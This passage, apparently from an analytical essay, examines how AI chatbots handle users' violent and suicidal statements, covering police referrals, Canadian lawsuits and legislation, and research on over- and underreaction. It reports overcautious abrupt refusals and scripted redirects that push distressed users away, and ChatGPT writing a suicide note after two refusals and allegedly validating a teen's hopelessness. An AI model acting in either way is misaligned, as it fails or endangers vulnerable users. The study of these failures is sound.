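By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. It no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, because it had realised that a dangerous user might not discuss all three. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

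The new criteria fit what threat assessors have learned, because few attackers would spell out all three details in one place. They also cover more people who will never attack anyone, including some novelists and some people who are only angry. How many more depends on what OpenAI looks for instead, and its April 2026 policy mentions "structured criteria" for rating the risk but doesn't list them. O'Leary's statement that the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account is weak evidence that the criteria work, because she already knew what the user had done. The harder test is picking out such an account among all those whose users never attack anyone.

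In October 2026, OpenAI announced further restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reported that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If ChatGPT repeatedly ends a user's chats because the user seems fixated on violence, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

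Ending a chat could interrupt someone who is developing a plan, but it could also stop a conversation that was calming the person down. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge opened another account after being banned. Repetition is also an unreliable sign of danger. The frightened father might return to the same thought about his daughter every night, hoping for reassurance, and software could easily classify that as fixation.

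### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company had not disclosed the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, the figures for earlier quarters, or the number of users and conversations the referrals came from.

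If ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals would be one for every four million of them. Referrals would then be very rare, but that doesn't show whether they were justified. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish how many users its software flagged for violence, how many of those its staff investigated, and what the police found when they followed up. Nobody outside the company can tell from the 200 referrals alone what share of dangerous users it reports.

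OpenAI publishes more about other matters than about its referrals to the police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. These are not referrals, because the authorities initiated them. The page also lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation over the same six months. American law requires online companies to report apparent child abuse material they find, but no similar law covers threats of violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including referrals by country or their outcomes.

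### What happened to some of the people reported

OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports on two cases. One case involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The BBC News Brasil article *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that about two months of his conversations with ChatGPT led police to believe he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and end his own life. He had asked about poisons and written that he had offered someone money to kill him and the boy. He had also asked where his urge to kill people came from.

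OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The state police received the case on 16 June 2026 and arrested him on 19 June, a day before they believed he would act. A court freed him on 13 August, after 54 days, because the police still had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues, according to Rijo, that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

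The court ordered his release because of the delay, so the order doesn't show that he was harmless. The message about money, if true, describes an attempt to arrange a killing, and police could investigate whether he made that offer. But he could also have been a suicidal man asking for help with an urge that horrified him, and ChatGPT's replies might show which reading is better. So far the case is evidence that a referral can lead quickly to an arrest, but not that this referral prevented a murder.

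asiae.co.kr's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a 25-year-old in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation. He had given a target and a time, so this case probably didn't depend on the looser criteria.

Anthropic has also reported users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. The first comes from a police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a gun and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday, which would have been too late if he had meant to attack that weekend. He told the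 Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.

About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company told the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged her with making a written threat, a serious crime in Florida. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary. The charge could stand whether or not she posed a threat. A court may have to decide whether someone who writes to a chatbot, believing that nobody else will read it, has threatened anyone.

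Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for contacting the police or an account of who decides. He doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet in either case.

### Lawsuits and Canadian law

Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but no law requires an AI company to do so. Families from Tumbler Ridge have asked the courts to hold OpenAI responsible anyway. The mother of a badly injured 12-year-old sued in British Columbia in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan. Seven families sued in California, and Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) that school staff and students were joining them. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims.

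British Columbia's premier blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the cases, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Days later, the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). If these claims go ahead, judges will have to consider whether a company that reviews and bans a user has any legal duty to the people that user might hurt.

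In June 2026, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that one person will kill or seriously injure another. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because the risk need not be imminent. But the bill would not directly require companies to report anyone, and it states that they need not search for harmful content. According to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

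The bill would also make large chatbot services interrupt a conversation and direct the user to a human crisis service. They would have to do this when a user expresses any suicidal ideation, or an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. The widower might trigger an interruption, depending on how a regulator read "ideation". The warehouse worker should not, because he has only imagined killing his supervisor.

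The bill would require companies to describe how they refer users to the police and disclose how often they do it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). These disclosures would provide some of the information missing from OpenAI's figure. The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026 a parliamentary committee was finishing its hearings, and MediaPolicy.ca expected it to turn to amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Much of the debate has been about other parts of the bill. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), law professor Geist's account of his testimony, concentrates on the proposed social media ban for under-16s, online hate and the many details left to later regulations.

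### The case for reporting more readily

A user who confides suicidal thoughts can ask an assistant to respect his own choices, but that argument doesn't extend to choices about other people's lives. The warehouse worker's supervisor never agreed to bear a risk so that the worker could write in private. Failing to report a real threat can also do much more harm than reporting an innocent user. A police visit may frighten and humiliate that user, but eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, most of them children.

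A low chance of an attack may also be enough to justify looking further. Unlike a company, the police can check whether someone owns a gun, has a record of violence or has frightened other people, and they don't have to begin with an arrest. If one referral in a hundred led them to someone preparing an attack, and they handled the other 99 with a careful conversation, many people would think the referrals worthwhile. A company that waited for certainty would report only users who announce a target and a date, and the studies of attackers suggest that many of the most dangerous never do.

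OpenAI and Anthropic already scan and read conversations, so by the time staff conclude that a user may be about to kill someone, the user has already lost much of the privacy at stake. Not telling the police would not restore it.

### The case for reporting less readily

OpenAI's software had to examine the conversations of hundreds of millions of people to find 200. Most people have had violent fantasies, and some will stop writing about them if they learn that software is checking their messages for signs of crime. These will include people whom a conversation might have calmed, and perhaps a few whose messages would have exposed a real plan. Others will move to models that run on their own computers, where no company can see their messages.

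A referral to the police can also harm the user in ways a company can't undo. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody without a charge, and the woman in Florida faces a serious criminal case over words she describes as a diary. OpenAI's April policy lets users appeal a ban but mentions no way to contest a referral. A referral may not always lead to a careful conversation, since some police forces are violent, and OpenAI hasn't said which countries it sends reports to.

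Legal pressure could make this worse. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece, warns that AI companies would become intermediaries between users and the police, with unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue. A company that risks blame for every missed attack but almost none for a needless report will tend to report too much. The government's review of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. That protection restrains the state, and a government that tells companies when to pass on private conversations comes close to searching those conversations itself.

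### What should count as grounds for a report

The safety case for reporting someone to the police is stronger, and the privacy case against it weaker, when they have taken steps towards an attack than when they have only expressed violent thoughts. A violent fantasy is such weak evidence of a coming attack that a report based on one would nearly always be a false alarm. Getting a weapon while fixated on a particular person, following that person and trying to hire a killer are all much rarer than fantasies and much closer to an attack. OpenAI was probably right to stop expecting users to state a target, means and timing, provided that it now looks for this kind of behaviour and doesn't just accept vaguer statements.

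Its first safety report could show whether it does so. The most useful figures would be the share of referred users who had taken a concrete step, the share whom the police cleared, and the number of users who attacked someone after staff had investigated but not reported them. Tumbler Ridge is the only case of that last kind for which OpenAI has publicly explained its decision, and one case is not enough to set a threshold.

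## What overreaction costs

The case for treating expressed thoughts as an emergency also assumes that an emergency response helps, even though most people who get one were not about to act. If an assistant answers the student's complaint about her exam with a helpline number, she may close the window. If police come to her door, she may never again tell anyone that she can't go on. Researchers have studied the harshest response, involuntary admission to hospital, far more rigorously than the mildest, so the evidence is weakest for the ways assistants most often overreact.

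### Scripted messages and abrupt refusals

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm a safeguard can do by cutting off a distressed user. It is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than from whatever upset the user. In their account, a user confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and comes to feel safe. Then a message triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot switches to a stock phrase. The user may feel rejected or ashamed just when they most need support, and may be slower to seek help next time, from people as well as chatbots.

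Ni and Yang take this mechanism from psychotherapy, where suddenly ending treatment counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics. They acknowledge that a chatbot has no professional accountability and shares no goals with the user, so the comparison is loose. Their paper is mainly conceptual and offers a framework for others to test. Its main example is one anonymised post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted.

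For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include a polite change of subject. In the interviews, one user remembered feeling ashamed, and another said the refusal was like losing a friend. When one man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the assistant advised him to see a doctor, and he felt that it was treating him like a child.

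The survey ratings were milder than these stories. Participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both groups together rated the effect within the first few hours at 3.49 and the lasting effect at 4.07, so on average they expected a refusal to do slight harm at first but no lasting harm. Most of the descriptions came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which should have pushed the ratings down. But the ratings are opinions about written descriptions, and nobody measured how distressed a user was before and after a real refusal.

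Some users also change their minds. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but he later decided it had been right. He added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

Users seem to mind much less when an assistant gives a helpline number and keeps talking than when it refuses to talk. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of them, and 97.9% of those people endorsed the practice. When participants ranked six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, their favourite was to acknowledge what the user had said and then show crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately.

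Participants objected more to generic or repetitive replies, which 81.2% of them had received. Of those people, 64% said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who received such replies more often also reported more bad outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for distress. A single survey can't show which came first, and this one left out anyone who had stopped using chatbots more than a year earlier, some of whom may have quit because of such replies.

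The obvious defence of the scripted message is that an unwanted phone number takes a few seconds to read, while missing a real case can lead to a death. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that 988, the American suicide and crisis line, reduces callers' immediate risk. If one user in ten thousand survives because of the number, that outweighs the irritation of the others.

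That defence assumes that the message leads people to call. Ajmani and colleagues also note that few people call a helpline after seeing one in their search results. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and the user contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 1.86, so a useful effect is still possible. Suggesting that the user contact a friend or relative, however, was associated with twice the odds of them contacting someone they trusted. Both the harm and the benefit of the standard message are therefore poorly measured, although chatbots give it almost every time. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found a referral in the first reply of 99.7% of simulated conversations, even when the user had expressed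 only a passive wish to be dead.

Making assistants refuse less would not fix this. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal signal that produces refusals in two language models. The models engaged more with posts about suicide, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes worse. Giving models a response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. Another language model graded the replies against a rubric, so the experiment did not measure how a suicidal reader would feel on getting them.

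### Hiding suicidal thoughts

Overreaction may do greater harm months later, when the person feels suicidal again and tells nobody. According to a page by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, 31% of patients in therapy had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes an analysis suggesting that about half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a professional or researcher asks.

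In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled.

The 70% includes only people who had hidden their thoughts and covers every kind of practical consequence, so it doesn't mean that 70% of patients fear hospital. Blanchard and Farber also suspect that many clients exaggerate the danger, so a therapist who has never sent anyone to hospital can lose a client's trust because of what the client believes other therapists do. Explaining in advance what would and would not lead to hospital might restore some of that trust.

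Real overreactions probably add to the fear. In interviews by Richards and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2018), patients said that perceived overreactions, especially any mention of hospital, could damage their faith in care. A therapist interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that clients often get upset when she has to act on their suicidal intent, and that some decide to tell her nothing more in case she calls the police again. She can try to repair the relationship at the next appointment, but an assistant may not get that chance because the user can switch to another assistant.

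There is much less evidence that people hide things from assistants. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees moved to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her requests, and Django Ellenhorn posed as a student. These two cases don't show how many users leave or learn to phrase their messages to avoid triggering safeguards.

The reasons people give for confiding in assistants suggest that the number could be large. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and said nobody would be there to watch him if she were hospitalized. Her fear is realistic, and a helpline number would not remove it. If assistants involved other people as readily as she expects a doctor to, she would lose her reason for confiding in an assistant.

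People at higher risk also had a weaker preference for being handed over to resources or a human. Varadarajan and colleagues scored how strongly each participant preferred replies that offered either of these over replies that kept the conversation going. Scores could range from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. On average, the highest-risk group therefore had almost no preference either way. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last.

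If the people in most danger are the first to stop writing, an assistant that escalates more often will hear from fewer of them, and a larger share of its flags will be false alarms. This is an inference from people's stated preferences, and no study here followed users to see whether they stopped writing. Even a user who tells an assistant everything is no safer if telling it never leads to anything useful.

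### Police visits and rescue without consent

Even signposting can have consequences that the developer does not control. Tang and colleagues report that American crisis lines may trace a caller and send police when they detect an imminent risk. One of their interviewees avoids 988 because she fears that a call could bring the police to her home for a welfare check. Her fear is evidence about why people avoid helplines, but it doesn't show how likely a police visit is, and Tang and colleagues don't say how often these visits happen.

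Alerting a relative can have similar results. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes the procedure for involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Anyone worried about a person can call a public hotline, where an official decides whether the case merits an evaluation. Officials approve 84% of these calls. Police then take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, can order a stay of up to five days. Friends and family make nearly half of all referrals. A parent who gets an alert from OpenAI and doesn't know what else to do could easily start this process for a teenager who was only venting.

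Some harms of such a visit are obvious without a study: the fright, the neighbours watching and, for the Brazilian farmer, weeks in custody. These accounts don't show how often a visit also leads to injury or prevents a death. There is much better evidence on what happens to people whom a doctor then decides to keep in hospital.

### Involuntary admission

Suicide is unusually common in the weeks after people leave a psychiatric hospital. Doctors admit people they already believe to be in danger, so this doesn't show that hospital treatment caused the deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 patients would die without hospital treatment and that treatment saves half of them. Ten still die, compared with three of 1,000 less troubled people whom doctors send home. The hospital patients die more than three times as often, even though treatment halved their risk.

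Martinez (2026), in *Emergency Psychiatry*, summarises a nationwide Swedish study of suicide after involuntary care. Such a study can show how large the risk is and who needs following up. To find out what admission itself does, researchers need to compare people who were equally ill beforehand, but they can't ethically create those groups by detaining people at random.

Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 in Allegheny County between June 2014 and the end of 2023. In a busy emergency department, whichever doctor becomes free takes the next patient, and they used this near-random assignment to compare outcomes under doctors who differ greatly in how many people they detain. Doctors near the lenient end hospitalised 64% of their patients, compared with 93% for those near the strict end.

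The argument has four steps:

1. On the same shift at the same hospital, chance largely decides which doctor a patient sees, so strict and lenient doctors see similar patients.
2. Strict doctors hospitalise more of them.
3. If the strict doctors' patients do worse afterwards, the extra admissions are the likely reason.
4. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in admissions gives the effect of one extra admission.

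Suppose a lenient doctor hospitalises 700 of 1,000 patients and a strict one hospitalises 900 of a similar 1,000. If two more of the strict doctor's patients die than of the lenient doctor's, the 200 extra admissions account for those two deaths, so admission raised the risk of death by one percentage point among those 200 people.

The result applies only to people like those 200, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would send home. Emanuel and colleagues call these cases judgment calls and estimate that they made up 43% of everyone evaluated. Without admission, 1.1% of this group would have died by suicide or overdose within three months, and 3.3% would have been charged with a violent crime. Admission raised the first figure by 1.0 percentage points and the second by 2.6, nearly doubling both.

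Part of the explanation may be that people lose their jobs and homes when they are suddenly absent. More than half of the patients had worked in the previous year. Earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the quarter after the evaluation. Admission also raised the use of homeless shelters in the following month by 1.5 percentage points among people who had not stayed in one in the past year. Emanuel and colleagues found little sign that patients died because they had lost their tolerance for drugs, or that admission changed how many got continuing care.

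#### How far to trust the result

The writer Freddie deBoer attacked the study in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He doubts that patients are assigned to doctors at random, and that doctors affect what happens later only by deciding whom to admit. Welle, a data scientist for the county, answered him in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*. Welle's reply to the first point is convincing. The researchers compared the patients of strict and lenient doctors by age, sex, past charges, reason for referral and other factors, and found no significant differences.

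DeBoer's second objection is harder to dismiss. A doctor who sends more people home may also listen better or make a better plan with them, and what looks like a benefit of release would then be the effect of a good doctor. Emanuel and colleagues point out that other staff take over once a patient is admitted, which weakens the objection for patients who stay but not for those who leave. They concede that nobody can directly test the assumption that doctors who release more patients don't also give better care.

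The outcome also combines suicide with overdose, including accidental overdose, so the figures don't show how many of the extra deaths were suicides. This is a working paper about one county, where doctors detained 78% of the people they evaluated. Emanuel and colleagues believe a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012 made doctors there more cautious, much as Tumbler Ridge did with OpenAI. Where doctors detain fewer people, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit from being detained. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence than a comparison of death rates. In the same data, a simple comparison of people who were and were not hospitalised showed no significant difference.

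The study can't show how admission would affect the woman who has decided to end her life tonight. Almost any doctor would probably keep her in hospital, and Welle accepts that a hold may be quite helpful in such clear cases. Some people are grateful afterwards. DeBoer credits a stay in hospital with saving his life, and Welle doesn't dispute it. In their *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*, Emanuel and colleagues warn against concluding that all involuntary admissions do more harm than good, though they think doctors in the county overuse them.

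The result may not apply to everyone an assistant might flag. The hypothetical detector raised about 62 false alarms for each person it correctly flagged. If all 63 were hospitalized against their will, and admission raised the risk of death by one percentage point for each of the 62 wrongly flagged people, it would cause about 0.6 deaths in three months. French figures suggest about 38 attempts for every suicide, so preventing one attempt would save about 0.03 lives on average.

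That estimate probably overstates the harm, because police bring people to an emergency department only after something alarming has happened, and half of those in the study had reportedly attempted suicide. Most flagged users would start from a much lower risk. If admission doubled each person's risk instead of adding a full percentage point, it would cause about 0.02 deaths, close to the number it would prevent. The result also depends on how deadly the one attempt would have been. Doctors would also send many of the 62 home. But neither estimate makes a good case for detaining people because they were flagged, and both leave out the lost jobs and homes.

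### The burden on crisis services

A false alarm also takes up the time of someone who could be helping another person. In Allegheny County, doctors must evaluate a person for involuntary admission within two hours of arrival, and this usually takes priority over an injury like a broken rib, so each needless evaluation makes other patients wait. Welle told Aftab that a ten-day stay can cost the government as much as six months' rent.

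The county has measured how much its patients cost, but not how much of that was spent on people who didn't need to be there. People evaluated in the previous three years made up 1.5% of those enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and accounted for almost a quarter of its spending on mental health and addiction. Most of them were very ill and had high costs before and after any one evaluation, so these figures are little help in estimating what a false alarm costs.

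The burden an assistant could create has to be inferred from its scale. American hospitals detain an estimated 1.2 million people a year, or about 23,000 a week. The hypothetical detector would flag 60,900 ChatGPT users worldwide every week, more than two and a half times as many. Emergency departments could not evaluate even a modest share of them without neglecting other patients, and the 960 flagged users who were about to attempt suicide would have to wait with the rest.

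Helplines are better placed to handle false alarms, because they exist to take calls from people who are not about to die, so the widower would not be wasting anyone's time by calling one. But Ajmani and colleagues note that the people who answer are often overworked volunteers, and a caller in danger may hang up if nobody picks up. How much an assistant adds to their workload depends on how many users call the number it gives them. If hardly any do, the standard message burdens helplines little but also does little good.

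## What underreaction costs

When an assistant treats someone in danger as if they were venting, it may miss a chance to prevent a death. Whether it had that chance depends on what else it could have done and whether the user would then have acted differently. Two deaths of ChatGPT users have shaped this debate. In one case, a journalist's family has shared the chat log, while in the other, most public information comes from a lawsuit that OpenAI disputes.

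### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had moved in with her parents a few months earlier, anxious and sleeping badly, and they had helped her find a therapist and doctors. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the log to NPR, whose account appears in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

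ChatGPT did several things right. When she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery, it praised her for saying so, urged her to see a professional, suggested a safety plan and gave her the number for the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she called. It also refused twice to write her suicide note, but wrote it the third time she asked. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* describes the third response as helping to edit the note.

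According to Reiley, ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter Sophie was to attempt suicide. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot responded to Sophie's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day, when they had started and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist.

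Writing a suicide note counts as a preparatory act on the Columbia form, so the assistant had reason to ask about a plan at the first request, and more reason at each later one. It was right to refuse to write the note, but refusing didn't address the risk of suicide.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told NPR it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. It also pointed to Trusted Contact, which did not exist when Sophie died. When asked more generally about suicide and chatbots, Sam Altman said the company relies on expert opinion but "experts also aren't sure what to do". Reiley called this the wrong answer. She and her husband chose not to sue.

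### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, affirmed his bleakest thoughts, gave him detailed information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. It concedes that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, but calls them perfunctory. The many ChatGPT messages it quotes are better evidence than its claims about why OpenAI designed ChatGPT as it did, but the family's lawyers selected them.

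OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the company as saying he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, LexisNexis reported. The company submitted the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, so outsiders can't check how typical the quoted messages are.

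Both sides could be describing the conversations accurately. An assistant can recommend a helpline a hundred times over several months and still answer a question about a method on another night. The number of recommendations is therefore weak evidence of whether ChatGPT underreacted.

The case has not been resolved. In February 2026, a judge coordinated it with 11 others against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. Matthew Raine had opposed coordination and OpenAI had supported it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit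 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families could win by proving that a defect caused harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

### What single cases cannot show

Neither case shows how often assistants fail people in danger. Reiley learned what had happened only because a friend looked at a laptop, and other families may never look. If a conversation persuaded someone to call a friend and stay alive, journalists would probably never hear of it. Counting lawsuits doesn't help much either. Some of the coordinated cases are about delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and most bereaved families never sue.

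Many users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The global suicide rate is roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, and some would have written to ChatGPT about their despair beforehand. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of distressing logs whether ChatGPT raised the suicide rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

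It is just as hard to tell what would have prevented a particular death. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter Sophie would have let more of her distress show to other people, and "might be alive today". That is plausible, but people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and Sophie, whose father is a psychologist who studies depression, was deeply ashamed of hers. The log doesn't show whether she would otherwise have told her therapist what she told ChatGPT, or told nobody.

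Reiley also gave ChatGPT the manuscript of her book about Sophie and asked it to judge its own conduct. It replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but that this did not prove it had caused Sophie's death. That distinction is correct, but the reply is not independent evidence, because Reiley had just given her own account of events to a system that critics fault for agreeing with its users.

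She wants OpenAI to give researchers the conversations of users who have died. Altman has refused to release them without those users' consent. The conversations would show how ChatGPT failed, but to learn which failures contributed to the deaths, researchers would also need the chats of people who wrote similar things and survived. If ChatGPT had agreed with the survivors' hopelessness just as often, that agreement would be a less likely cause of the deaths.

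### How an assistant can underreact

The simplest form of underreaction is missing an indirect sign that someone may be about to act. Someone who writes "I've found someone to take the dog" may get only tips on moving a pet. OpenAI gave a different example in August 2025, in which a user who has not slept for two nights cheerfully says they can drive around the clock because they are invincible. At the time, ChatGPT might have responded with curiosity and so reinforced the belief. Assistants can catch more of these signs by reading more carefully and asking more questions, but questioning everyone who gives away a dog will also annoy many people who are moving house.

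Sophie's case was different, because she stated her suicidal thoughts outright. Better detection of suicidal language would have added nothing.

#### Agreeing with hopelessness

Suppose the widower writes that his daughter has her own life now, and the assistant replies that it makes sense he feels left behind. Then he writes that she would manage perfectly well without him, and the assistant says it can hear how tired he is. Both replies are kind, but neither questions what he said. After 30 such exchanges, he may be more certain that nobody needs him, even though a reviewer would not consider any single reply dangerous.

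Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, tested for this sort of gradual harm by red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for failures. Six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character AI, acted as therapists for 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems over 369 sessions. A separate language model played each patient. The researchers also gave each patient scores from 1 to 5 for internal states, including how hopeless they felt and how strongly they held a negative belief about themselves, such as being worthless. These scores could rise or fall in response to what the therapist wrote.

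A therapist could therefore harm a patient without writing anything shocking, by leaving them more convinced that they are worthless. Steenstra and colleagues argue that harm in therapy usually builds up this way, and that tests of single replies can't detect it. They also found outright failures, in which agents validated patients' delusions or did not de-escalate suicide risk.

The method's weakness is that the patients are programs. Their hopelessness rises when a model of human psychology predicts that it should, and a reply that upsets a simulated drinker might not upset a real one. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers have a similar problem, because the conversation doesn't really affect someone who is only acting as a patient. The results are a good reason to look for gradual harm in real conversations, but they don't show how common it is.

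The Raines' complaint contains a possible real example. When Adam wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT allegedly replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". When he later wrote that knowing he could kill himself was calming, it allegedly answered that many people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might say something similar, because some people do find the thought calming and hearing this could make him feel less ashamed, but would then ask how often he thought about suicide and whether he had a method in mind.

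Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots flatter and validate because companies design them to keep people engaged. OpenAI says it doesn't aim to hold users' attention, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than the model before it. Either way, an assistant can sympathize with the widower without agreeing with him. It can tell him that his evenings sound unbearably lonely and still ask what makes him think his daughter would manage without him.

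#### Supplying details and keeping secrets

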